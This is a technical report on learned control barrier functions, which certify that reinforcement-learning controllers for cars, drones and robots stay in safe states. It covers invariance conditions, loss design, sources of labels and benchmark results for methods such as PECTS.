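# Learned control barrier functions as safety certificates for reinforcement-learning policies

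## What a barrier function certifies about a policy

A control barrier function assigns a number to every state of a controlled system, such as a car, a drone or a walking robot. Wherever the number is zero or more, the controller has at least one action that keeps it at zero or more. These states form a region that the system never has to leave. If the region contains no collisions or falls, a controller that keeps the system inside it is safe for as long as it runs. Control engineers have written these functions by hand since the 2000s. In a learned control barrier function, a neural network computes the number, usually because nobody can write the function by hand, and the controller it protects is often trained with reinforcement learning. The guarantee and the assumptions behind it are easiest to understand for a hand-written function.

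In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial. At each step the system is in a state s (for a car, its position and speed), the controller takes an action a, the system moves to a next state s′, and the controller receives a numerical reward. The triple (s, a, s′) is called a transition. A policy π is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, and training adjusts it to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. This objective does not rule out crashes, because other rewards can outweigh even a large penalty for crashing. The learner also has to try actions whose outcomes it does not know. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) describes this need to explore as a serious limit on the use of learned policies in real life. One common remedy is to cap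 the expected total of a separate cost signal. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) points out that such a cap is weaker than a constraint at every time step, since a policy can satisfy the cap on average and still drive into a wall on some runs.

### Unsafe, viable and irrecoverable states

The unsafe states are those that a user or a sensor marks as failures, such as a collision, a fall or an overflowing tank. A policy must do more than avoid these states at the next step, because momentum and weak actuators can make failure unavoidable well before it happens. A car travelling at 6 m/s, with brakes that deliver at most 2 m/s², needs nine metres to stop. If it is eight metres from a wall, it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. A state like this, where failure has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided, is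 irrecoverable. A state is viable if some policy that starts there avoids every unsafe state forever.

The boundary that matters for control separates viable states, from which the best available policy can keep the system safe indefinitely, from all others. No sensor can detect this boundary; a bumper switch, for example, registers a collision only when it happens. A barrier function can establish that a state is viable without computing the system's entire future.

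### Forward invariance

Let h be an admissibility score, usually called a barrier function, that is zero or more at states where the policy is judged allowed to be. (Some papers score state-action pairs instead.) The certified set is all states with h(s) ≥ 0. Papers differ on the sign. Guerrier and colleagues take h ≥ 0 as safe, while Kushwaha and Biron take h ≤ 0 and note that the other convention is more common. This report uses h ≥ 0 for allowed states and reverses inequalities from papers that use the opposite sign.

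A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. To prove this for the certified set, one needs the invariance condition

h(s′) ≥ κ·h(s), with κ between 0 and 1,

on every transition that the policy makes from a certified state. Suppose also that the system starts at a state s₀ with h(s₀) ≥ 0, and that no unsafe state has a score of zero or more. Then the system never reaches an unsafe state. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. At step 0 the state is certified, by assumption. If the state at step t is certified, then h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ κ·h(sₜ) ≥ 0, because neither κ nor h(sₜ) is negative, and so the state at step t + 1 is certified too. Every state on the trajectory is therefore certified, and no certified state is unsafe. Chaining the inequality also gives h(sₜ) ≥ κᵗ·h(s₀): the margin may shrink geometrically, but it cannot cross zero.

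Every assumption is necessary. A score that equals 1 everywhere satisfies the invariance condition in any system, but it also certifies every crash state as safe. A score that equals −1 everywhere violates no condition because it certifies no states, so the policy has no certified state to start from. The invariance condition must hold at every certified state, and a machine with continuous positions and speeds can have infinitely many. Most problems with learned scores arise because a training set contains only finitely many transitions. If transitions are random, the inequality must hold for every possible next state.

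The induction needs only that h(s) ≥ 0 implies h(s′) ≥ 0, which is weaker than the full invariance condition. This is the case κ = 0, and it amounts to forward invariance over a single step. A score can pass this weaker test and still drop from 100 to 0 in one transition, so a high score doesn't mean that the boundary is more than a step away. A larger κ limits how fast the score may fall, and κ = 1 forbids any fall. If the inequality also holds outside the certified set and κ is below 1, a system that a gust of wind has pushed to h = −1 must reach at least h = −κ on the next step, which moves it back towards the set. Kushwaha and Biron note that the discrete form is practical for reinforcement learning because it can be evaluated on sampled transitions, without derivatives.

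Most of the theory is older and uses continuous time. There the condition limits the rate of change of the score, ḣ:

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. With the simplest choice, α(h) = c·h for a positive constant c, the score decays no faster than exponentially, h(t) ≥ e^(−ct)·h(0), and between two samples Δt apart this is the invariance condition with κ = e^(−cΔt). Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s: a set is forward invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every point of its boundary, provided that the gradient of h is not zero there. The proviso is easy to overlook. Take a point x that drifts to the right at unit speed, and the score h(x) = −x³. The certified set is x ≤ 0, ḣ equals zero at the boundary, and the point crosses the boundary regardless, because the score is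 flat at exactly the place where the test looks at its slope. The discrete-time induction has no such proviso, since it never uses a gradient.

### One policy's actions, or some action

In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, used such a score to prove that a system cannot enter an unsafe region, without computing the set of states it can reach. Their barrier certificate B has the opposite sign. It is positive on unsafe states, zero or negative on the initial states, and does not increase along the motion at any point where B = 0. The drifting point is a counterexample to this version too, because with B = x³, initial states x ≤ −1 and unsafe states x ≥ 1, it meets all these requirements as written and still reaches the unsafe states. Their stricter version, in which B may not increase anywhere, rules this example out. Their system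 has disturbances but no control input, so for a learned controller the theorem applies to the machine and one fixed policy together, and the invariance condition concerns the transitions that the policy's actions produce.

A proof of this kind does not help an engineer who has not yet chosen the actions. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) gives this as the reason for defining a control barrier function (CBF). The function h is a CBF if at every certified state at least one available action satisfies the condition. In continuous time, this means that the largest ḣ any available action can achieve is at least −α(h).

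Replacing "the policy's action" with "some action" changes what the score proves. A CBF describes the machine and its actuators, so even a machine with a valid CBF can be run by an unsafe policy. The CBF guarantees safety only if the policy always chooses from the allowed actions, those that satisfy the condition at the current state. For continuous time, Ames and colleagues showed in 2019 that any Lipschitz-continuous controller (one whose rate of change has an upper bound) that does so keeps the certified set forward invariant. They also added the proviso about the gradient, which the 2016 paper had left out. Conversely, a barrier certificate for any one policy is also a CBF on its certified set, because the definition requires only that a suitable action exist, and the policy's own action is one. In reinforcement learning, every training update changes the policy, so a barrier certificate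 proved for one version may not hold for the next. A CBF stays valid as long as the dynamics and the actuators stay the same, although its condition still has to be enforced.

If any control law keeps a closed and bounded set forward invariant, and the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, then h is a CBF on that set, so the CBF condition rules out no such set. This result can fail for unbounded sets. The 2016 paper describes a two-dimensional system with a forward-invariant set on which ḣ has no lower bound at any fixed positive value of h, so no function α satisfies the CBF condition. This exception matters little for robots with bounded joint angles and speeds. The harder problem is finding a set that some controller can keep forward invariant, because the theorem assumes such a set and gives no method for finding one.

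### What came from Lyapunov theory

The idea of pairing a score with a condition on how it changes comes from stability theory. A Lyapunov function V is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. Its existence proves that the system converges to the target, without anyone having to solve the equations of motion. In the 1980s, Sontag and Artstein extended the idea to systems whose controller has not yet been chosen, using what is called a control Lyapunov function (CLF). *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) presents the CBF as the same extension applied to barrier functions.

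| What the score proves | Under one fixed policy | With a suitable choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| The system converges to a target | Lyapunov function: V̇ ≤ −γ(V) | CLF: some action gives V̇ ≤ −γ(V) |
| The system stays in a set | Barrier certificate: ḣ ≥ −α(h) | CBF: some action gives ḣ ≥ −α(h) |

Here γ, like α, is an increasing function that is zero at zero.

A Lyapunov function must decrease until the system reaches its target, so the system can never leave a region of the form V ≤ c once it has entered. Several early barrier methods kept this property by requiring ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the certified set, which was too restrictive. A car parked a hundred metres from a wall could never start driving towards it, because any approach lowers h. Relaxing the condition to ḣ ≥ −α(h) lets h fall quickly far from the edge of the set, but not at all at the edge.

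Invariance also doesn't guarantee progress, since a car that never moves satisfies every barrier condition. Ames and colleagues therefore combined a control Lyapunov function for the goal and a control barrier function for safety in one optimisation problem in 2016. A slack variable lets the controller violate the Lyapunov inequality, with a penalty, but never the barrier inequality. In their simulation of adaptive cruise control, the car holds its set speed of 22 m/s when the road allows it and otherwise slows to the speed of the car ahead.

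### A car and a wall

Return to the car, now at distance d from the wall and moving towards it at speed v. Let u be its deceleration, at most 2 m/s² and negative when the car accelerates. The stopping distance under full braking is v²/(2·2) = v²/4, which suggests the score

h = d − v²/4,

the room that would be left after an emergency stop. The unsafe states are those with d < 0, and none of them is certified, since h ≥ 0 implies d ≥ v²/4 ≥ 0. At 10 m and 6 m/s the score is 10 − 9 = 1. At 8 m and 6 m/s it is −1, although the car has hit nothing yet; even under full braking it would reach the wall at 2 m/s.

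Because d falls at rate v and v falls at rate u, the score changes at ḣ = −v + v·u/2. Full braking makes this zero at any speed, so it satisfies ḣ ≥ −h wherever h ≥ 0, and h is a CBF. At 10 m and 6 m/s the condition is −6 + 3u ≥ −1, so the car must brake at 1.67 m/s² or more. At 8 m and 6 m/s it would have to brake at 2.33 m/s², which is more than its brakes can deliver. A controller that can change its braking only every half second must brake slightly harder than the continuous formula requires. With κ = e^(−0.5), about 0.61, the discrete condition at 10 m and 6 m/s requires 1.72 m/s².

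In this example the certified set contains every viable state, but this is not true of barrier functions in general. Assuming a maximum braking deceleration of only 1 m/s² gives h = d − v²/2, which is also a valid CBF. Its value at 10 m and 6 m/s is −8, even though the car can stop from there with a metre to spare. A negative score means that the proof does not cover the state, which may still be viable.

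A CBF becomes a safety mechanism through a filter that stands between the policy and the machine. The policy proposes an action π(s), and the filter returns the available action a that

minimises ‖a − π(s)‖² subject to ḣ(s, a) ≥ −α(h(s)),

or, in discrete time, subject to h(s′) ≥ κ·h(s) for the next state s′ that a dynamics model predicts. For the car the constraint works out as u ≥ 2 − 2h/v. At 10 m and 6 m/s, a policy that proposes to brake at 0.5 m/s² gets 1.67 instead, and one that proposes 1.9 gets 1.9. At 50 m and the same speed the bound is about −11.7, so that even violent acceleration passes. As h approaches zero the bound rises to 2, exactly what the brakes can deliver, and below zero the problem has no solution.

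If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as a force or torque does in many robot models, the constraint is linear in the action and the search is a quadratic program, which fast solvers can handle. Ames and colleagues mention controllers of the related Lyapunov form that solved such programs 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale cars. A filter can also replace the whole controller rather than correct its action. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* describes switching logic that checks at every decision period whether the advanced controller could take the system outside the certified set before the next decision. If it could, the logic switches to a baseline controller, which the certificate proves can recover. In reinforcement learning, a filter can run during or after training, or serve as a teacher for the policy.

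### Why hand design runs out

The car's score required only one formula from school physics. It is an example of a general method that Ames and colleagues described in 2019. The designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, here full braking, and scores each state by the smallest distance from failure that occurs while the system carries out the manoeuvre. For the car, that minimum is d − v²/4. For a robot with dozens of joint angles and velocities, there is usually no formula, and the designer has to simulate the manoeuvre from each state. The filter also needs the gradient of the result. Ames and colleagues warn that this becomes computationally challenging as the number of dimensions grows.

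Designing a barrier function takes care even for cars. For cruise control, the 2016 paper starts from the rule that the gap to the car in front, in metres, should be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second, and turns it directly into a barrier function. The simulated controller kept the gap but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration, because the score did not account for limits on wheel force. An appendix derives two replacements that do. One gives the largest possible safe set if rolling resistance is ignored, and the other has a simpler formula but certifies a smaller set. The lane-keeping score has the same form as the score for the car and the wall. It is the room left in the direction of sideways travel minus the distance needed to stop that travel. However, it is also positive for a car that is already outside its lane and moving back in, so its certified set contains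 unsafe states. Ames and colleagues fix this by intersecting the set with the lane itself, and prove that a controller which keeps the car in the larger set also keeps it in the intersection if it starts there.

Another problem arises when the action does not immediately affect the score. If the car's designer had used h = d, the rate of change of h would be −v, which does not depend on the braking. At 6 m/s and a tenth of a metre from the wall, no action could keep h positive. Position limits on robots generally have this problem. Some constructions use higher derivatives of the score, but the 2016 paper notes that its own may fail when the actuators have limits, and it leaves that case open.

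If the equations of motion and the sets are polynomial, a program can search for a polynomial score and prove the inequalities by writing the relevant expressions as sums of squares. For other systems, Prajna and Jadbabaie write that constructing a barrier certificate is generally not easy, and that even checking whether a given function is one is hard. The polynomial method also needs the equations of motion, which may be wrong or missing for a robot in contact with an unfamiliar environment. Guerrier and colleagues add that designers often cannot express the safety they want as a formula and do not know in advance how large the safe set could be. They give these as reasons for fitting the score to data from the system instead.

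## Learning the score from labelled safe and unsafe transitions

A designer can learn an admissibility score from labelled transitions without a formula for the score or the equations of motion. A sensor or a person who recognises failures supplies the labels, and the machine's log supplies the transitions. There are good reasons to think this should be enough. If some controller can keep a bounded set of states forward invariant, a CBF for that set exists, subject to the proviso about the gradient. A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. And because the conditions on a barrier function are inequalities, a program can measure how badly a network violates them at each recorded state, and gradient descent can reduce the violation. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey of such methods, adds a reason to prefer networks to polynomials. With n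 state variables, the size of a network's first layer grows in proportion to n, whereas the number of terms in a polynomial of degree d grows roughly as n to the power d.

### The three-term loss

Write [x]₊ for the larger of x and 0. Given some states with safe labels, some with unsafe labels, and a set of transitions, training adjusts the network to minimise

L = w_safe · mean of [ε − h(s)]₊ over the safe states
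 + w_unsafe · mean of [ε + h(s)]₊ over the unsafe states
 + w_inv · mean of [κ·h(s) − h(s′)]₊ over the transitions.

The safe and unsafe terms are hinge losses. Each is zero when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least the margin ε, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The last term, the invariance penalty, penalizes every transition on which the score drops below κ times its previous value.

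Training with only the hinge terms produces an ordinary classifier. For the car and the wall, the classifier could be the plain distance h = d, which the brakes cannot always keep positive. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, make this objection to an earlier method that fitted a support vector machine (a standard classifier) to safe and unsafe regions. Its training did not ensure that an action existed that could keep the system inside the learned region.

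Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) used an early version of the three-term loss in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*. They trained together a policy, a barrier function and a Lyapunov-like function for reaching a goal, with known equations of motion and known initial, unsafe and goal sets. Their ideal loss penalises the worst violation anywhere in each set, so a loss of zero would prove that the conditions hold throughout. Finding the worst violation is hard, so in practice they drew 500 random states from each set and penalised the average. They averaged before applying the hinge, so a state that breaks a condition by 1 and another that meets it with 1 to spare together add nothing to the loss. The loss above prevents this cancellation by applying the hinge to each sample first.

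Because the sampled loss proves nothing by itself, Jin and colleagues also checked the inequalities on a grid of points, tightening each one to cover the gaps between points. For a drone model with six state variables, the grid had 500 points, fewer than three per axis, and the tightening was 10⁻⁴, which is enough only if the function is almost flat. The barrier term still helped in simulations of a cart balancing a pole. A policy trained only to reach the goal drove four of five plotted trajectories through the unsafe region. With the barrier term added, trajectories from the same starting points stayed out of it.

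*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* stresses that zero loss on samples is only statistical evidence that a certificate is valid. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves that zero loss does certify safety in the special case where both the system and the network are monotone. Roughly, this means that a larger state never leads to a smaller next state, and a larger network input never gives a smaller output. Checking one state is then enough to cover a whole range of states. A robot that has to steer around obstacles will not usually have this structure.

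### Margins, weights and rare failures

The loss needs a positive margin ε, because with ε = 0 a score of zero everywhere satisfies all three terms and certifies every unsafe state as safe. The size of the margin is meaningful only with a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest amount by which the score can change per unit of distance between states. Without that limit, multiplying h by a large enough constant would satisfy any margin.

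Such a limit L lets a finite set of samples cover a continuous region. Suppose every state in some unsafe region lies within a distance r of a sample at which h ≤ −ε. The score can rise by at most L·r between the sample and the state, so if L·r is smaller than ε, the score is negative throughout the region. Robey and colleagues prove this and point out that the requirements can contradict each other. Where safe and unsafe regions touch, some safe sample and some unsafe sample are at most about 2r apart. If their scores must differ by 2ε, the slope between them is at least ε/r, but the covering argument requires L to be below ε/r. If the spacing is equal on both sides, making the safe margin smaller than the unsafe one resolves the contradiction. Sampling the unsafe side more densely also works.

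Designers usually tune the loss weights by hand. The weights reflect how much worse it is to certify an unsafe state than to reject a safe one, but their effect also depends on how many samples each class has, and failures are rare. If a log held 100,000 safe states and 100 unsafe ones, and training averaged over all of them together, a network that misplaced every unsafe state by 0.2 would add only 0.0002 to the loss. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) averages over each class separately, which would raise that loss to 0.2. Each sample labelled unsafe would then count a thousand times as much as one labelled safe, even if the label were wrong.

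### When the terms conflict

The three terms can be impossible to satisfy together, even on a single transition. For example, if a recorded transition s₁ → s₂ has s₁ labelled safe and s₂ labelled unsafe, with ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.9, the hinges require h(s₁) ≥ 0.1 and h(s₂) ≤ −0.1, while the invariance condition requires h(s₂) ≥ 0.9·h(s₁). The loss is piecewise linear, so its minimum lies at a corner, and there are three candidates.

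| h(s₁) | h(s₂) | Requirement that fails | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | invariance condition | 0.19 · w_inv |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | unsafe label of s₂ | 0.19 · w_unsafe |
| −0.111 | −0.1 | safe label of s₁ | 0.211 · w_safe |

With equal weights, the lowest loss is 0.19, and s₁ stays certified although the next recorded state is a crash. The crash's score isn't even determined, because every value of h(s₂) from −0.1 to 0.09 gives the same loss. Doubling only the invariance weight is worse, because the loss is then lowest when s₂ is certified too. Doubling only the unsafe weight leaves the invariance condition violated. If both weights are doubled, those two solutions each have a loss of 0.38, and the optimum moves to h(s₁) ≈ −0.11, so s₁ is no longer certified. In general, the optimum violates the safe label once both other weights exceed w_safe/κ, whatever the margins are.

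This correction does not reach far back in time. Suppose we add one earlier transition s₀ → s₁, where s₀ also has a safe label, and keep the doubled weights. Rejecting s₁ now means either rejecting s₀ too or breaking the invariance condition between them. Rejecting both gives a total loss of about 0.43, while scores of 0.1 at s₀ and 0.09 at s₁ give about 0.37, so s₁ is back in the certified set. Excluding both states would require unsafe and invariance weights above about 2.3 times the safe weight, and excluding ten states in a row would require about 19 times. A car that can no longer stop may spend dozens of recorded steps on its way to the wall, and a collision sensor would label every one of them safe. A smooth network gives neighbouring states similar scores, which complicates the arithmetic, but a low total loss can clearly coexist with a certified set that leads straight into failures.

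### Whose action the penalty should use

The invariance penalty compares a state's score with the score of the next state, which depends on the action. The simplest choice is the logged action. If the penalty is zero for that action, at least one action meets the invariance condition at that state, which is all the definition of a CBF requires. But a positive penalty doesn't mean that every action violates the condition. Suppose the car is 0.3 metres from the wall at 1 m/s and can change its braking every half second. Full braking would stop it in 0.25 metres. If the driver in the log coasted, the car hit the wall within the half second, and the penalty lowers the score of a state from which the car could have stopped. At 2 m/s, full braking would not have prevented the crash, but the log would contain the same labels, safe and then unsafe.

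The definition of a control barrier function requires only one good action per state, but the penalty applies to every recorded action, so recorded actions are most informative when they come from a competent driver. A reinforcement learner that explores will record many poor actions.

Jin and colleagues instead computed the penalty with the action of the policy they were training. The score is then a candidate barrier certificate for that policy, and training can also resolve a conflict by changing the action, which is impossible with a fixed log. This requires a model or simulator to predict where the policy's action leads, and the penalty changes with every policy update.

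*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) also uses the policy's action, in systems with random transitions. Its condition applies to the average score of the next state, so the method simulates several successors of each state and averages their scores before applying the hinge. Using only one successor would bias the penalty. For example, if h(s) = 0.1 and the next score is 0.3 or −0.1 with equal probability, the average is 0.1, which satisfies the condition with κ = 0.9. The penalty should therefore be 0, but a single sample gives either 0 or 0.19, which is 0.095 on average. Training does not guarantee a valid barrier, so the paper relies on a monitor to catch violations while the system runs.

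The third option is to use the best available action, as the definition of a CBF does. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a score to binary labels by regression, then uses a transition model estimated from data to check whether every state has some action that meets the barrier condition. If the check fails, it refits the score. Searching over actions takes little computation when the action enters the dynamics linearly and each actuator has fixed limits, because the best action then has every actuator at one of its limits. For other systems, the search requires solving an optimisation problem at each sampled state. With a learned model, the search also tends to pick actions whose outcome the model overestimates.

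The right action to use is the best action if a safety filter will correct the policy on the machine, and the policy's own action otherwise.

### Where the labels come from

A collision sensor is the easiest source of labels, but it doesn't detect when a crash has become inevitable. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a simulator instead. The simulator tries every manoeuvre in a fixed library from each state and labels the state safe if at least one keeps the vehicle clear for T seconds. This is close to the evasive-manoeuvre method that Ames and colleagues described in 2019, but with a network fitted to the results to avoid simulating manoeuvres during operation. A small library may miss safe states, and adding manoeuvres can only add safe labels. A short horizon can cause unsafe states to be labelled safe, since the vehicle may still hit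 something after T seconds unless the manoeuvre ends at rest.

After training, the same method subtracts a margin η from the score, using the smallest η for which no unsafe state in a held-out set is certified. This corrects network errors that show up in the held-out states, but not simulator errors, which also affect the held-out labels.

Often the only available data are demonstrations by someone who avoided failures. Robey and colleagues draw a small ball around every state the expert visited, treat the union of the balls as the region to certify, and sample artificial unsafe states from a thin layer around it. At each expert state, the score must exceed a margin and satisfy the continuous-time invariance condition with the expert's recorded action. If the samples are dense enough and the Lipschitz constants small enough, the score is provably a valid CBF, but the proof requires known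 equations of motion. Their experiments covered a planar problem and two aircraft avoiding each other. In one version, the demonstrations came from people playing a video game.

The artificial layer may label safe states as unsafe, because a state the expert never visited is not necessarily dangerous. The certified set can never extend beyond what the expert happened to show. Filling a layer with samples also becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, the 2021 follow-up by Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, allows for bounded errors in the dynamics and sensor models and tests the method on driving from camera images in the CARLA simulator. It replaces the sampled layer with expert states at the edge of the data, which it finds with a nearest-neighbour test and labels unsafe, although the expert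 passed through them without harm.

*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) also does without recorded actions. Training treats the expert's states as safe and those of a learner imitating the expert as unsafe. For a linear α, a transition meets the invariance condition by the margin h(s′) − κ·h(s). Training raises this margin on the expert's transitions and lowers it on the learner's. Two imitation methods were tested on a small robot car, in 20 hardware trials per method, with obstacles in positions unseen in training. Without the barrier term they collided in 10 and 6 trials, and with it neither collided. With the barrier term, one method reached the goal in 13 trials, but the other reached it only once and so may have avoided collisions partly by making little progress.

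The labelling rule is hard to defend as a definition of safety, because as the learner becomes more like the expert, the same states are labelled both safe and unsafe. Vishwakarma and colleagues themselves warn that the score may suppress safe behaviour that the demonstrations underrepresent.

### Inferring what the expert avoided

Inverse constraint learning uses more information from the same kind of demonstration. It assumes access to a reference controller that pursues the expert's goal without regard to safety. Where the expert departs from this controller, the expert was presumably avoiding something. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, train a constraint function to distinguish the states that the expert visits from those that their current filtered controller visits. They update the filter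 with the new constraint, collect new trajectories, and repeat. They cite a proof that an ideal version of this procedure recovers all the states from which failure is unavoidable, so those states would be labelled unsafe.

They then let the reference controller run without a filter, label the states it passes through with the learned constraint, and train a barrier function with the three-term loss. Running it unfiltered addresses the class imbalance, because a controller that has already become safe visits few unsafe states. In their simplest task, training instead on the trajectories collected while the constraint was still changing raised the collision rate from 0 to 2.2 per cent. They also restrict the invariance term to transitions between states labelled safe, which removes the conflict described above. With perfect labels this loses nothing, since only a bad action can lead from a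 viable state to an irrecoverable one. But if the labels are wrong, the restriction excludes transitions on which the invariance term could have exposed the error.

Yang and Sibai compared their inverse constraint learning method with the method of Lindemann and colleagues and with a network trained on reference labels from the CBF that generated the demonstrations. On an inverted pendulum, the collision rates were 0.2 per cent for inverse constraint learning, 5.0 for Lindemann's method and 0.6 for the reference labels. On a simple car they were 1.8, 69.3 and 0.3 per cent, and on a six-variable quadrotor 17.1, 75.0 and 1.5 per cent. A slower version of inverse constraint learning, which retrains the barrier function in every round, lowered its quadrotor rate to 9.3 per cent. Yang and Sibai describe their results as comparable to those with reference labels, which is fair for the pendulum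 and the car but not for the quadrotor. Even with the reference labels, the quadrotor crashed in 1.5 per cent of runs, so good labels and the three-term loss did not produce a valid certificate there.

The labels also depend on the threshold at which the learned constraint counts as violated. Yang and Sibai found that performance was highly sensitive to this threshold, and used values between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the task.

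### PECTS: learning the labels, the dynamics and the score together

Many of these methods assume equations of motion, a simulator or a reference controller. Kaypak and colleagues assume less. Their method, Probabilistic Ensembles with CBF-constrained Trajectory Sampling (PECTS), requires no prior knowledge of the dynamics, the reward function or the unsafe states. At every step, a safety sensor reports a set of nearby states, each labelled safe or unsafe, and the method stores the safe and unsafe states in separate buffers. A third buffer holds the states the robot visited and the actions it took there. PECTS periodically retrains both a dynamics model and the score on these data.

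The dynamics model is an ensemble of neural networks. Each member predicts a mean and a variance for the next state and the reward, and each trains on a different resampling of the data, so that their disagreement indicates where data are scarce. The score is a network with a built-in bound on its Lipschitz constant, which the experiments set to L = 1, and its output lies between −1 and 1. The bound also makes it cheap to account for randomness. The average score of the next state can't be lower than the score of the average next state by more than L times the typical spread. PECTS therefore requires of every action a, for the ensemble member e in use,

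Γ(s, a) = h(μ) − κ·h(s) − L·√(total variance) ≥ 0,

where μ is the predicted mean of the next state and κ = 0.95. This is the invariance condition with a deduction for noise. For the simulated unicycle the deduction is about 0.0013 if the model has learned the noise correctly, so a robot that stands still meets the condition only where its score is at least 0.026. On the real system the condition holds only if the surplus in Γ also covers the error of the dynamics model. If it does hold, it yields a bound on the probability of leaving the certified set within a given number of steps.

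Training minimises the three-term loss, with Γ in the invariance penalty. The penalty uses recorded actions and next states predicted by the model, averaged over all members of the ensemble. To be cautious, Kaypak and colleagues set the unsafe weight to 2 and the safe weight to 1, and made the safe margin smaller than the unsafe one. The covering argument of Robey and colleagues requires the same ordering of margins when samples are equally spaced.

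A planner, rather than a separate policy network, chooses each action by looking 25 or 40 steps ahead (0.5 or 0.8 seconds). It draws a batch of random action sequences around the previous plan and simulates each with a group of particles, with every particle using a randomly chosen ensemble member at every step. If any particle violates Γ ≥ 0, the planner replaces the actions up to that point with the start of a safe sequence from the same batch. It then shifts the centre of its search towards the sequences with high predicted reward, draws and checks a second batch, and executes the first action of the best sequence. Similar planners execute a weighted average of the sequences, but PECTS avoids this because averaging a safe sequence that passes a pillar on the left with one that passes it on the right could produce a sequence that hits the pillar.

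When every sequence in a batch violates the condition, the planner starts again from zero actions. After five failed attempts, it enters a recovery mode that ignores the task and the hard constraint and looks for the actions with the largest expected Γ, giving more weight to early steps. The planner used recovery mode early in training, less often later, and never in the final evaluation.

Kaypak and colleagues simulated three vehicles, each with a radius of 0.1 metres and a top speed of 1.5 m/s. The unicycle sets its speed and turning rate directly. The Ackermann car has a steering angle that takes time to change. The double integrator is a point mass that can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² along each axis, so it has momentum. In one task, the reward is highest on a circle of radius 1.5 metres, but walls 1.25 metres on either side of its centre cut across the circle, so the path with the highest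 reward is unsafe. The other task is to reach a random goal among obstacles.

Three of the baselines, PPO-Lag, CPO and CUP, are reinforcement-learning methods that limit the expected total of a cost signal. The fourth, PETS with a safety classifier, is a planner similar to PECTS. It learns from the same sensor but has no invariance condition, and subtracts 1,000 from the predicted reward for a state classified as unsafe. The two planners trained for 500 episodes and the others for 5,000. Each entry below gives the average reward (circle) or the percentage of goals reached (goal), followed by the percentage of episodes without a violation, over five trained policies with 200 episodes each.

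| Method | Unicycle, circle | Unicycle, goal | Car, circle | Car, goal | Double integrator, circle | Double integrator, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECTS | 1195 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | 1154 / 100 | 98.0 / 100 | 1107 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| PETS with classifier | 1275 / 100 | 90.8 / 100 | 1239 / 89.5 | 77.4 / 100 | 1149 / 100 | 99.5 / 100 |
| PPO-Lag | 1234 / 97.9 | 89.8 / 94.5 | 1262 / 94 | 3.4 / 84.8 | 1270 / 100 | 99.3 / 86.4 |
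| CPO | 528 / 94.7 | 44.2 / 99.7 | 266 / 100 | 0.3 / 99.5 | 289 / 99.9 | 100 / 98.4 |
| CUP | 1137 / 76.6 | 84.1 / 91 | 1267 / 85.3 | 4.5 / 82.6 | 1240 / 80 | 98 / 81.4 |

PECTS was the only method with no violations in any task. When the methods are ranked by safety and then by performance, it comes first in four of the six tasks. The classifier also had no violations in five tasks, and it earned more reward than PECTS on all three circle tasks. But on the circle task with the Ackermann car, it violated the constraint in 10.5 per cent of episodes. It also reached fewer goals with that car, 77.4 per cent against 98.0 for PECTS. The invariance condition may well explain the difference, but the two planners also treat unsafe sequences differently (one repairs them and the other penalises them), so the experiment doesn't isolate the condition's effect.

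The labels also contained more knowledge of the vehicles' dynamics than the phrase "safety sensor" suggests. The unicycle and the Ackermann car can stop within a single step, because speed is part of the action. Nearly every collision-free state is therefore viable for them, and a laser scanner that detects overlap with an obstacle gives almost the right labels. The double integrator needs up to 0.375 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s along one axis. Its sensor computes how fast each sampled state approaches each laser point, and enlarges the robot's body in proportion to the square of that closing speed before testing for overlap. Stopping distance also grows with the square of speed, as in the hand-written score d − v²/4 for the car and the wall. The sensor's design therefore built knowledge of braking into the labels, and none of the experiments on the three vehicles tested whether the invariance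 penalty can discover irrecoverable states from collisions alone. Kaypak and colleagues acknowledge that systems with momentum need such elaborate sensors, which they list as a limitation, and they have yet to try PECTS on a physical robot.

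## Searching a learned model for violations while the policy trains

A collision sensor can label a state unsafe only after a collision. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, object that a method that learns safety by contrasting safe and unsafe trajectories must therefore cause failures before it can prevent them. On an inverted pendulum with two state variables, the earlier methods they tested went through at least 80 unsafe trajectories. The objection is weaker when the unsafe labels come from a simulator or from a sensor like the one in PECTS, which labels nearby states that the robot has not entered.

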